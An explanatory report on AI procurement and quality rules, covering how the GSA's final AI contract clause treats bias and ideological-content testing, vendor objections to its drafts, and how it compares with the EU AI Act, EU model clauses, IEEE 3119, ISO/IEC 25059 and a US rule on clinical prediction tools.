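Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes a March draft of GSA's clause that let the government test a model against the principles and end the contract if it failed. The June draft made the duty stricter, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final text drops the list of principles and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological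 judgments". Contractors must use reasonable efforts to make the model "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. If asked, contractors must also supply documentation and test methods related to the principles. The government can run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses.

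A test for equal error rates compares the decisions a model makes about different groups of people, while a test for ideological neutrality examines what a model writes about contested subjects. The fraud model that flagged honest younger customers four times as often as honest older ones writes nothing about contested subjects, so a neutrality test would not detect its problem. A chatbot that added political commentary to its letters could fail the neutrality test even if it answered every group's questions equally well. The neutrality test needs questions on contested topics and an agreed way to judge the answers, while the error-rate test needs real cases with known outcomes and the group each person belongs to.

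The government's right to test for "bias" is broad enough to include error rates by group, but an agency would have to choose the measure and the largest acceptable gap itself. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that testing for bias is reasonable but that she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use it to reject models over views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees the same risk but thinks the shorter final text leaves much less room for it.

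### What vendors objected to

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft's "unbiased AI" terms and to the possible exclusion of open-source models, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft departed from normal commercial practice and had an unclear scope. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, wanted the clause phased in and said that developers of open-weight models could not meet the duties it passed down to them. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download often has no contract with the people who use it, so it is hard to see how it could promise a government agency anything.

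GSA met some of these objections. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's position that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The rules on foreign control exempt models whose code and training data are public along with their weights, but not models with only their weights public. The June draft had already added a chance to fix problems before termination and a cap on the costs of removing a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final cap is 25% of the affected order.

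Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language, calling the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". She seems right about testing, since a vendor cannot show that it meets a standard nobody has defined a way to measure. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, said the final text was better but could still keep some companies out of the government market.

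### Other rules and standards

Several other laws and standards deal with the quality of AI models, and they differ mostly in how much a seller has to measure.

| Instrument | Reliability | Robustness | Fairness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Notice if performance gets worse | No specific test | Agency may test for "bias" | In force since October 19, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 and related articles | Declare accuracy and how it was measured, and perform consistently | Withstand errors, faults and attacks | Check data for bias, and report results by group where appropriate | Postponed to December 2027 for most high-risk uses |
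| EU model contract clauses | The Act's duties as contract terms | The same | The same | Voluntary, last updated in March 2025 |
| IEEE 3119 | Buyer decides what to ask | Buyer decides | Buyer decides | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Defines the term | Counts it as part of reliability | Only within broader social and ethical risks | Voluntary, published in 2023 |
| US rule on clinical prediction tools | Disclose performance on test data | Disclose results on outside data, if any | Disclose fairness on test data | In force since January 2025, with a proposal to remove it |

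Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most demanding. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include most hiring tools and credit scores. They must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and keep it throughout their life, and the seller must state in the instructions their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act sets no number, so a seller could declare a single figure, such as 92% accuracy, with all the problems that brings. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

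A public body can put the EU's model clauses in a contract now, before those dates. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. In the full version, the supplier promises the buyer to meet the Act's requirements, and an annex states the expected accuracy. A buyer could make that annex much more like an acceptance test by adding a pass mark, a number of test cases and the largest acceptable gap between groups.

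IEEE 3119 guides public bodies through defining the problem, questioning vendors, evaluating a proposed system, negotiating the contract and monitoring the system afterwards. It is useful for buyers who don't know what to ask, but sellers can't be tested against it. ISO/IEC 25059 supplies vocabulary by adding AI qualities such as robustness and transparency to an existing quality model for software, but it doesn't specify how robust a system must be.

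The American health rule requires developers of certified medical record software to show hospitals facts about each prediction tool they supply, including what it predicts, the data behind it, and its validity and fairness in testing. Hospitals that bought the first Epic sepsis model would have benefited from knowing how it defined its outcome. If nobody has tested a tool on outside data, the developer can say that the information isn't available. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosures to reduce the burden on developers, so a hospital should check whether the rule still applies before relying on it in a purchase.

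### Whether buyers use these rights

GSA's clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, so it is too early to tell whether agencies will run their own benchmarks. Evidence from other buyers is mixed. In a survey of American hospitals that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 61% of those using prediction models had checked the models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Most had bought the models from the company that supplied their medical records system, and could have checked accuracy and bias with data they already held.

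Buyers can also be slow to change after a bad result. For example, many still used Epic's first sepsis model in 2025. Public rights can go unused too, as with New York City's hiring audit law.

Cost alone doesn't explain this, at least for checking a model's identity, since the API-TAIL team collected nearly 144,000 answers from real services for about $30. Quality tests cost more, mostly for grading, and need someone assigned to them. Zava recommends that, before a renewal, buyers find out who is responsible for their tests and bring that person into the negotiation.
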